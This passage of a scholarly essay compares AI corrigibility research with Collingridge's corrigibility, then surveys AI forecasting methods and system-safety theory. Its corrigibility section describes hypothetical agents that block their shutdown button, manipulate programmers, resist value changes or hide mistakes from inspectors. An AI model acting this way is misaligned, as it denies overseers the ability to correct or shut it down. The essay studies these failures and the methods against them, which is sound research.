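To make the problem precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements, or desiderata, for its utility function:

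1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious solution, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, is harder than it looks, as an invented example shows. The agent earns 10 points if it works normally and nobody presses the button. There is a 50% chance that someone will. With effort worth one point, the agent can either block access to the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm its programmers, which raises it to 90%. The programmers have to choose *r*, the number of points the agent earns for shutting down after a press. It earns one point less for refusing, so it always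 shuts down when the button is pressed.

| First action | Chance of a press | Points if nobody presses | Expected score, *r* = 0 | Expected score, *r* = 20 | Expected score with the correction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Alarm the programmers | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

With *r* = 0, working normally is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and blocking the button is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the agent blocks it. With *r* = 20, shutdown is worth so much that the agent alarms its programmers into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make someone else press it.

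In this example, the agent behaves well if *r* is between 7.75 and 10.25. But if it loses only a tenth of a point by manipulating people, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and a more capable agent would presumably find ways to manipulate people and lose fewer points. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, because an agent that wins the lottery, for example, then has more to lose from shutdown.

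Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts itself. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI would simply try to seize the detonator or control the guard, unless it somehow did not care whether the explosion happened. The version in the 2015 paper, which Armstrong co-wrote, combines a normal utility function Uₙ with a function Uₛ that rewards shutdown:

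U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a₁) if someone does

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, and E is the average score the agent expects in the case named after the bar. The correction term f adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. In the example, working normally gives f = 10 − *r*, so a shutdown is worth *r* + 10 − *r* = 10, the same as carrying on. The other two actions are worth 9 whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, so it works normally. It still shuts down when told to, because f is already fixed by then and it would lose a point by refusing.

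However, the correction also makes the agent behave, before the button matters, exactly as if it were sure that nobody would ever press it. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It will not make even a small extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button. If the machines keep running after a press, Uₛ falls, but f rises by the same amount.

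The agent also has an incentive to avoid bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable with a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases. They were less hopeful about the machinery, and concluded that no solution yet met all five requirements.

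The philosopher Thornley later proved that agents meeting a few conditions that look harmless will often try to prevent or cause a press of the button, even when they must give something up to do so. Others have questioned the requirements. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it ever escaped human control. He argues that such an AI's incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues feared.

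### How the machines got the word

In May 2014 Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI, commented on a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper. Miles suggested the name "Corrigible Reasoning" and gave the dictionary definition of "corrigible". AIs that did not meet it would be "incorrigible". Five months later, on 18 October 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented corrigibility as a new problem area in its announcement *New paper*.

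In a later online discussion about the history of the term, Yudkowsky objected to crediting Miles. He recalled coining the word himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a workshop, though he warned that his memory was often unreliable. When someone produced the Facebook comment, he thanked them and agreed that Miles had invented the word. He added that inventing a concept and naming it are separate achievements. Without that comment, a historian would probably have trusted Yudkowsky's recollection, because he was one of the paper's authors, and got the origin of the word wrong.

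The comment makes borrowing from Collingridge unlikely, because Miles cited a dictionary and the joke about "incorrigible" AIs relies on the everyday meaning. The 2015 paper's reference list is further evidence, since it includes neither Collingridge nor anyone else who wrote about technology policy. Five of its eight entries are by people who wrote about the dangers or motives of advanced AI. The other three are a classic book on game theory, a philosophy article on decision theory, and a report on an evolved electronic circuit that ended up working as a radio.

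Someone at either institute might still have come across Collingridge in conversation, but they would probably have heard about the dilemma, not corrigibility. Genus and Stirling reviewed how writers on responsible innovation, a research policy movement that grew up in the 2010s, had used his work. These scholars were the most likely to know it well, but they cited him often without engaging with him much, and most invoked only the dilemma. Some discussed corrigibility, but they rarely took up the hedging circle, insensitivity to error, or his warnings about dogmatic experts and very large projects. Part of the idea of corrigibility also survived as "responsiveness". Genus and Stirling give many examples, but they rely on their own reading of the literature and do not count citations.

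Croy had already applied Collingridge's corrigibility to artificial intelligence in a 1996 article, which ends by comparing two kinds of educational software. Expert systems would take over teaching decisions, such as marking students' work, while decision support systems would give teachers information and leave the decisions to them. Croy judged decision support more corrigible because people adapt quickly to situations nobody planned for. He thought that relying more on the computer would make a system harder to correct, unless computers came to equal human judgment and learning. The article appeared in a journal of philosophy and technology eighteen years before Miles's comment, and nothing suggests that anyone at MIRI had seen it.

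### How much of the idea is shared

Collingridge expected people to misjudge a technology's effects, and Soares and colleagues expected programmers to misstate an AI's goals. Both therefore focused more on being able to correct mistakes than on getting the first attempt right.

They also distrusted probabilities for much the same reason. One proposal for making an AI correctable is to leave it uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. Soares and colleagues imagine a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would be open to evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to turn it off and stop the drugging. Its uncertainty covers which drug to use but not whether the programmers chose the wrong goal. Collingridge likewise objected that planners assign probabilities only to the outcomes they can think of.

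The two literatures also share an unanswered question. Croy asked how much corrigibility a developer should buy. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on making sure that its shutdown mechanism still works. They note that it can't be "at all costs", since the agent might then waste enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. Reading Croy would have shown them that the question was already in print, but not how to answer it.

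The two meanings differ mainly in what resists correction. Collingridge wrote about firms and countries locked in competition, and about experts who defend the technologies they have built their careers on. In his account, the resistance comes from people and not from the technology itself. His 1982 account of control describes a controller who steers a system by reading signals about its behaviour and adjusting certain variables. This assumes that the signals are accurate and the controls stay connected. A capable AI agent acting to avoid correction could falsify the signals and disconnect the controls.

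An AI system could therefore appear to pass all of Collingridge's tests and still be a bad choice. It might be cheap, quick to install and easy to replace, with several competitors on the market. But if it hides its mistakes, nobody will discover them quickly, so the decision to install it was never corrigible in his sense. His advice to judge flexibility from the system alone fails here, because the system may behave differently when someone is inspecting it.

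The opposite failure is just as possible. Imagine a perfectly obedient AI that has run a country's hospitals for ten years. It would shut down as soon as anyone pressed the button, but nobody dares press it because nobody remembers how to schedule operations without the AI. The agent is corrigible as Soares and colleagues define the word, yet the technology is as entrenched as the car. Their model includes the chance that the programmers press the button and what the agent gains or loses, but not the harm a shutdown would do to everyone else.

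The AI concept also leaves largely open who should do the correcting. Soares and colleagues simply refer to "the programmers". *Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges in its impact statement that an AI that accepts new goals could be switched from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. It suggests that regulation or oversight bodies might decide who may make which changes. Collingridge was concerned with this question from the start, since he wanted people other than the usual officials and large firms to have more power over technology. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would get their way against powerful interests.

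AI corrigibility is not a reinvention of Collingridge's corrigibility, if the test is whether one idea can replace the other. For a powerful agent, Collingridge's kind nearly requires the AI kind, since people will struggle to reverse a decision if the machine is working against them, but the AI kind is far from sufficient. AI researchers did repeat part of his reasoning, especially the advice to plan for error and the suspicion of lists of known possibilities, and they seem to have done so independently. Even that may not be a pure reinvention, because Wiener had already warned in 1960 that people could lose the power to correct a machine with the wrong purpose. His warning is closer to the 2015 paper than anything in Collingridge, whose argument came largely from Popper.

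### The two meanings since 2025

Papers on AI now cite Collingridge, but mostly for the dilemma. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) starts from it to argue formally that society demands a higher standard of safety as AI becomes more capable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses it to discuss when to regulate AI, and notes that Collingridge favoured rules that adapt to new evidence.

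*Utility Engineering* (2025) developed the AI researchers' meaning into a measurement. The researchers described futures in which a language model's preference between two outcomes had been reversed, and tested whether the model liked those futures less when the reversal was more severe. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, although this did not show that they would act to prevent it. Collingridge's corrigibility would need different measurements, such as how much time and money it takes to replace a system.

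Other work has moved a little closer to Collingridge's concerns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats an AI's willingness to keep its users informed and in control as part of corrigibility, and warns that this may eventually conflict with the wish to let AI agents work on their own. As agents become more reliable, users may prefer not to be consulted. This is another case of the old problem that corrigibility requires giving something up, which here is convenience.

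Recent papers have also applied the AI term to people and institutions. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Soares and colleagues and proposes "philosophical corrigibility", the civic skill of holding a belief firmly enough to act on it while remaining open to revising it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats corrigibility together with reversibility, and asks why a superintelligent agent would accept constraints it could overcome. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that AI safety should aim to keep irreversible power within limits, instead of trying to prove that a model is correct in every situation. That aim resembles Collingridge's. A search for recent work found no paper devoted to comparing his corrigibility with the AI version.

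The closest match to Collingridge's ideas is in *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of what countries need in order to control the AI they use. Tran calls one requirement "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to order a correction and carry it out. Another is "retained option value", which means that a workable alternative still exists after a country has committed itself to a technology. These closely resemble Collingridge's corrigible decisions and open options, but Tran pays more attention to who holds the authority.

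Tran's example of changing cloud providers also shows how AI can become entrenched without resistance from the machine. A government may have full legal authority over a public service that runs on a company's cloud. To change providers, it would have to rewrite applications, move large amounts of data, rebuild the models it has adapted and retrain its staff, perhaps while the service is still running. Tran compared the United States, China and France using indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, and found that these indicators provide a good deal of information about resources but largely don't measure whether a country could correct a mistake or get out.

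## Forecasting AI: expert panels and scenarios

Preparing for advanced AI requires some idea of when it will arrive and what could happen on the way. By the late 1960s, futures scholars could address such questions by surveying a panel of experts over several rounds or by writing scenarios. AI forecasters also survey experts, though usually for only one round, and write scenarios. Their best-known scenario gives dates for a single course of events, whereas most scenario planners would have written several.

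### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to pool expert judgement without holding a meeting, where the most senior or talkative person can sway everyone else. A study usually goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel of experts, who answer by questionnaire and don't know who gave which answer.
2. The experts answer with numbers where they can, for example by naming the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening.
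3. The organisers work out the median, which has half the answers on either side, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. They send these figures to the whole panel and ask anyone far from the median to explain why.
5. In the next round everyone sees the reasons, and can either change their answer or defend it. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

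One argument for using the median is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, as Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method*. Suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, which makes the median 30. If the true number is above 30, the guesses of 10 and 20 are further off than the median, and if it is below 30, the guesses of 40 and 100 are. So when no one can tell which expert knows most, the median has at least an even chance of being as close to the truth as the answer of an expert picked at random.

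This guarantee is weak, especially when everybody errs in the same direction. If the true number is 200, the median is off by 170, and the best guess is the outlier's 100.

### A machine with an IQ of 150

Gordon and Helmer (1964) made the method famous with *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and asked them to look up to fifty years ahead. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

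The science panel began by listing breakthroughs it thought necessary and feasible, and in later rounds it estimated dates for the resulting 49 items. The median date for one of them, the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. Across all the repeated questions, this range was typically about five eighths as wide in the final round as in the first.

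Gordon and Helmer could not say why the answers converged. They had reworded many questions between rounds to remove ambiguities, and some panel members had dropped out while others joined. The experts may have persuaded one another or may just have been answering clearer questions.

The automation panel had the same difficulty with a question about intelligent machines. In an early version, Gordon and Helmer asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They replaced this with an event that was easier to check, a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. For the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.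 Nineteen people replied to that round, and the median moved to 1990 while the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

The panel agreed more closely on this question than was usual in the study. On average, the middle half of the answers to a question ranged from about 0.67 to 1.67 times as far away as the median date. For an event expected in 26 years, that would be 1981 to 2007. Gordon and Helmer also asked when the experts would be 90% confident, and that date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. If the IQ question followed the same pattern, the panel would have been 90% confident of such a machine by about 2011.

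The forecast was decades too early. No computer did this in 1990 or 2000, and general systems that can answer such questions in plain English appeared only in the 2020s.

### RAND tests its own method

Dalkey tested the method on questions with known answers. In 1968 RAND put students from the University of California, Los Angeles into 14 groups of 11 to 30 and asked them about 350 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate worse and anonymous feedback made it better. Dalkey also found that large disagreements in the first round went with large errors, and that the members' combined ratings of their own knowledge gave a useful estimate of the group's accuracy.

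This is good evidence that feedback helps people recall and combine what they partly know, but weaker evidence that it improves forecasts. A student who has forgotten the exact length of a river still has some information about it, but people in 1964 had no memory of the date of the first intelligent machine to draw on, because it was still in the future.

Five years after Dalkey's report, RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which attacked the whole method. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the standards that American psychologists had set for questionnaires and experiments. In many cases the opinions of "experts" were indistinguishable from those of laypeople. The questions were often vague, there was no consistent rule for choosing experts, and the studies did not tie their questions to independently checkable outcomes. Sackman dismissed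 the experts' agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and advised companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown that it worked.

Some of Sackman's criticism was unfair to the 1964 study, which had discussed several of the same faults at length. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. They also argued that any method relying on expert judgement has these problems, usually to a greater degree. Sackman did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so the critique can't show that planners would have forecast better without it.

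Later checks give some support to both sides. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, returned to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic and that many of them had lost faith in the project. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviewed the 1964 RAND study and found correct forecasts about oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation, among others. The population panel did badly. It expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but Bauman noted that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that this panel's figures were well below a simple extension of past growth, and had wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic about population levelling off after more rounds.

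### Surveys of AI researchers

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Almost all expected computers to need at least twenty years to reach the level of an adult human, with answers split fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

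AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a summary of this poll and said in 2015 that it knew of no other survey taken within three decades of it. Open Philanthropy (2016), a large funder of AI risk research, called it "by far the earliest expert survey".

At least one other survey took place at nearly the same time. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study among AI experts. They described products that AI research might lead to, and asked when prototypes and commercial versions would appear and whether their uses were desirable. They presented the study at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, so AI researchers had encountered Delphi at one of their own conferences more than forty years before AI Impacts drew up its list of surveys about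 human-level AI. A survey about products could reasonably be left off that list, but anyone who found it would have learned that a more elaborate method was available. Open Philanthropy had saved a copy of the abstract by 30 May 2016.

The 1964 study looks more like an earlier survey of what Michie asked about in the first version of its question than in the IQ version. A computer that had become the most significant intelligence on earth would be at least as capable as Michie's machine, so the first version asked about the same thing or something stronger. The IQ version is only a proxy, since a machine could pass a written test and still be unable to run a shop or do research. The respondents also differed. Michie asked specialists in machine intelligence, while RAND's participants were mostly engineers, scientists, mathematicians and economists, and some answered questions meant for other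 panels.

On balance, the 1964 study should count as an earlier expert survey of when machines would reach or pass human intelligence, but not as a survey of AI researchers. The claim that Michie's poll was the only one for decades is right only if limited to surveys of AI researchers, and the Firschein study makes even that doubtful.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues later ran much larger surveys of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

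| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together. They were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than a century apart in 2022. Researchers also implied later dates for human-level AI when asked for its probability by a certain year than when asked for the year it would reach a certain probability. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, report that Grace regarded the survey answers as only weak evidence.

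Grace and colleagues found the wording effects by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the questions. In this respect their surveys were better than the 1964 study, where the wording changed along with everything else. The surveys also had far more respondents than the fourteen or fifteen that a RAND panel averaged per round.

The surveys of AI researchers kept Delphi's numerical answers and medians but dropped the feedback, the exchange of reasons and the further rounds. A second round could have shown respondents that their colleagues' dates for AI doing "every task" and "every occupation" were decades apart, and asked them to explain the difference. They might have corrected a mistake, or explained that they took "occupation" to include something a list of tasks misses, such as people's preference for a human priest. Without that step, nobody knows which date is closer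 to what AI researchers believed.

These surveys lack the steps that make Delphi more than an opinion poll, so they are not a reinvention of it. They need not have been borrowed from futures studies either, since polling is a standard tool across social science. A criticism of expert forecasts is a stronger candidate for reinvention. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Sackman had made the same complaint about expert panels in 1974.

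The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought multiple rounds back to AI forecasting in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, made forecasts over four months and four stages. They also tried to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. The tournament was much closer to Delphi than Grace's surveys are, although it added prizes. But the two groups hardly converged on how dangerous AI was, so adding rounds to the earlier surveys would not necessarily have produced agreement either.

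### One story or several

Scenario planning also has roots at RAND. Herman Kahn worked there on nuclear strategy in the 1950s, and Open Philanthropy notes that some people call him a "father of scenario analysis". In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a "surprise-free" world that continued existing trends, and variations in which something important went differently.

Companies made greater use of alternative scenarios. The best-known example is the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that included a sharp rise in oil prices, so managers had thought about an oil shock before the one in 1973. In a common procedure, which consultants later taught widely, planners pick the two forces that matter most and are hardest to predict, then combine two possible outcomes for each. For AI, the forces might be the speed of progress and the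 number of companies at the frontier, which gives four scenarios: fast progress with few companies, fast with many, slow with few, and slow with many. The planners write a story for each and check how their plans would fare.

Many scenario planners refuse to say which scenario is most likely because they fear that managers will treat it as the forecast and ignore the rest.

In "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe, often month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027. The story splits only near the end. In one ending, the race with China continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

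A scenario planner could object that such a story is bound to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Details tend to make a story more convincing, though they make it less likely to come true. Readers who reject the date may also reject the rest of the story, and those who accept it have no second story to use if progress takes until 2040.

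AI forecasters reply that a story with dates and probabilities can be checked. Alongside its narrative, the "AI 2027" team published separate forecasts that gave a range of dates for each milestone and made clear that several team members expected the milestones later than in the story. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) supports the case for numbers. Muehlhauser tried to learn how accurate old long-range forecasts had been and found it very hard, because many were too vague to judge and few stated how confident the forecaster was. Four unranked scenarios are also hard to check, because almost any future will resemble one of them. A funder splitting a budget between preparing for AI in 2027 and in 2040 also needs some idea of how likely each is, and will have to guess if the scenario planner gives no estimate.

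This is an old disagreement within futures studies as well as one between futures scholars and AI researchers. The 1964 study gave probabilities for almost everything, including a median estimate of 10% for another major war within ten years.

A frightening forecast may lead people to prevent what it describes. This problem is acute for "AI 2027", and Gordon and Helmer had already dealt with it. One of their panellists doubted that a probability could be stated coherently if stating it would change it, but they showed that it could. Let *x* be the probability that the forecaster announces, and *f(x)* the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. A forecast is consistent if *f(x) = x*. Suppose that *f(x)* = 0.6 − 0.5*x*, because people take more precautions the worse the forecast is. Announcing 60% would then lower the true probability to 30%, but announcing 40% would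 be consistent, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A consistent forecast always exists if *f* has no sudden jumps, although nobody knows what *f* is for a forecast about AI.

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and colleagues described a game in which participants act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. They credited wargaming and earlier work on role-play in forecasting as the sources of their approach. By then they had tried the game at more than thirty events, with three to seventy players. The players' choices determine what happens, so each session produces a different story, and a group that plays several times ends up with something like the scenario planner's set of contrasting futures. However, the players aren't a random sample of future decision-makers,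 so the share of games that end in disaster is not an estimate of the risk.

### Who was right about AI progress

The 1964 panel expected machine intelligence much too early. More recent forecasters have mostly expected advances too late, though they were too optimistic about robots' dexterity. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' forecasts with what happened. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021 and gave good answers to open-ended factual questions in 2022, both of which the experts had expected in 2026. But it could not yet fold laundry as well as the best humans, which they had expected by about the middle of 2021.

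The 2022 tournament allows a comparison between AI experts and superforecasters, who are people good at forecasting. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The superforecasters' forecast scores (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. The experts did better, but a forecast of 50% would have been much more accurate than either, with a score of 0.25.

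A wider comparison gave a similar result. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had passed that in July. Todd's own forecast for the difficult FrontierMath test was also much too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of the year, but the best score was already 94% in September.

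The company leaders' forecasts did well, but eighteen months is too short to tell whether they had insight or are habitually optimistic. They have commercial reasons to predict fast progress in any period, and progress in this one happened to be very fast.

After "AI 2027" was published, its authors first moved their forecasts later. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 then moved them sharply earlier. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for so large a revision. Publishing numbers does have the advantage that readers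 can see exactly how far the forecasts moved and why.

All this counts against the claim that AI researchers would have foreseen more if they had listened to expert forecasters from outside the field. Superforecasters, who have the best general record, did worse than the specialists on AI progress, even in a tournament where participants shared their reasons over several rounds. One likely explanation is that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust modestly. This method works well for elections and wars but badly when a technology improves faster than almost anything in the comparison group, and averaging the forecasts can't remove an error that the forecasters share.

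But superforecasting is only one kind of outside expertise. Scenario planners try to make sure that an organisation has a plan even for dates it considers unlikely, without promising to predict the right one. Todd's scores do not measure how well they do this. A government that assumed in 2022 that advanced AI was decades away might have gained more from one well-written scenario about 2027 than from a more accurate median forecast.

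Knowing the history of AI forecasting could even have made forecasts worse. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past predictions after encountering the view that people had repeatedly overhyped AI and that one should discount new forecasts accordingly. The 1964 panel's forecast of an IQ machine in 1990 seems to support that view. But anyone who responded by adding a few decades to every optimistic forecast would have been badly wrong about the 2020s.

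## Accidents in which every part works: system safety and alignment

By the 1980s, some sociologists and engineers had come to think that many accidents in complex technology did not fit the usual picture of something breaking, such as a pipe bursting or a program crashing. In some of these accidents, they thought, every part had worked as designed. AI researchers later reached a similar idea while thinking about machines that pursue the wrong goal.

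### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory concerns two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving people little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people run it, and he called such accidents "normal" for that reason.

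At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. The faults were small, and the operators responded sensibly given that they could not see how the faults fitted together.

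The theory implies that safety measures can themselves add risk, because a backup system is another component that can interact with the rest. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives the example of operators who receive contradictory instructions from two monitoring systems and don't know which to follow.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for decades with few accidents. Their examples of these "high reliability organisations" included air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, where staff study every near miss and anyone may raise an alarm. The dispute is unsettled, partly because a near miss may show either that the precautions worked or that the organisation was lucky. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because a complex system with a clean record may not have had its accident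 yet. But the successful organisations have two advantages that AI developers lack. Hendrycks notes that their operators usually know their technical processes almost completely, and that those processes have hardly changed for decades.

### Reliable but unsafe

Perrow's accidents usually begin with small failures that combine. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT and a leading figure in system safety, argued that accidents can happen without any failure. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A machine that often stops, but always harmlessly, is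 safe even though it is unreliable. The two qualities can even conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher.

Software makes this distinction more important, since a program does not wear out as a valve does. Leveson traces software accidents to a division of labour. An expert on autopilots, for example, decides how an autopilot should behave and tells a software engineer who doesn't know about autopilots. Anything the expert forgets to mention is missing from the program, even if the engineer makes no mistakes. She concludes that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In one of the cases she cites as evidence, software engineers working on a chemical reactor never learned that a water valve had to open before a catalyst valve,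 and apparently thought the order didn't matter. In another, an F-18 fighter got into a position that its engineers had assumed was impossible, and crashed because the software had no instructions for it.

She also criticises the idea that front-line staff can keep a system safe by using their own judgement. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, which works because there is little other traffic at sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The decision is right given what the pilot can see from the cockpit, but only someone who can change the runways or landing procedures can make it safe.

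### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent to the planet. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the descent engines were meant to switch off. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. Engineers knew that the sensors did this and did not consider it a fault. But the software engineers had worked from a specification in which such a signal meant that the lander was on the ground, so the program shut down the engines in mid-air. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* that this happened about 130 feet (40 metres) up and that the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

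This is the most probable explanation, but nobody can confirm it, because the lander could not transmit during its descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) investigated the loss and found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down early. But the board had no flight data to support this and could not rule out other causes, such as a landing site too rough for the spacecraft.

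Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) correctly reported that one more line of code would have fixed the problem, but this makes the accident sound like a programmer's slip. Leveson points out that the software requirements did not mention that the leg sensors could give false signals, or include an instruction to ignore them above 40 metres. A tester who compared the program with its requirements would have passed it. More reliable software would not have helped, and a slightly faulty program that missed the false signal might have kept the engines running.

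Leveson developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in the early 2000s for cases like this. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a program, a person or a government agency, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. Controllers form a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the level below. For example, a regulator constrains an airline, and the airline constrains its pilots.

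System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this model to find hazards before they cause an accident. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to applying the method to real systems. In the handbook, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) teaches the method using the lander as an example, roughly as follows.

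| Step | What the analyst asks | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | Which outcomes are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them? | Loss: the lander crashes. Hazard: the engines are off while it is in the air |
| 2. Control structure | What controls the process, and what feedback does the controller get? | A computer controls the engines, and sensors in the legs report touchdown |
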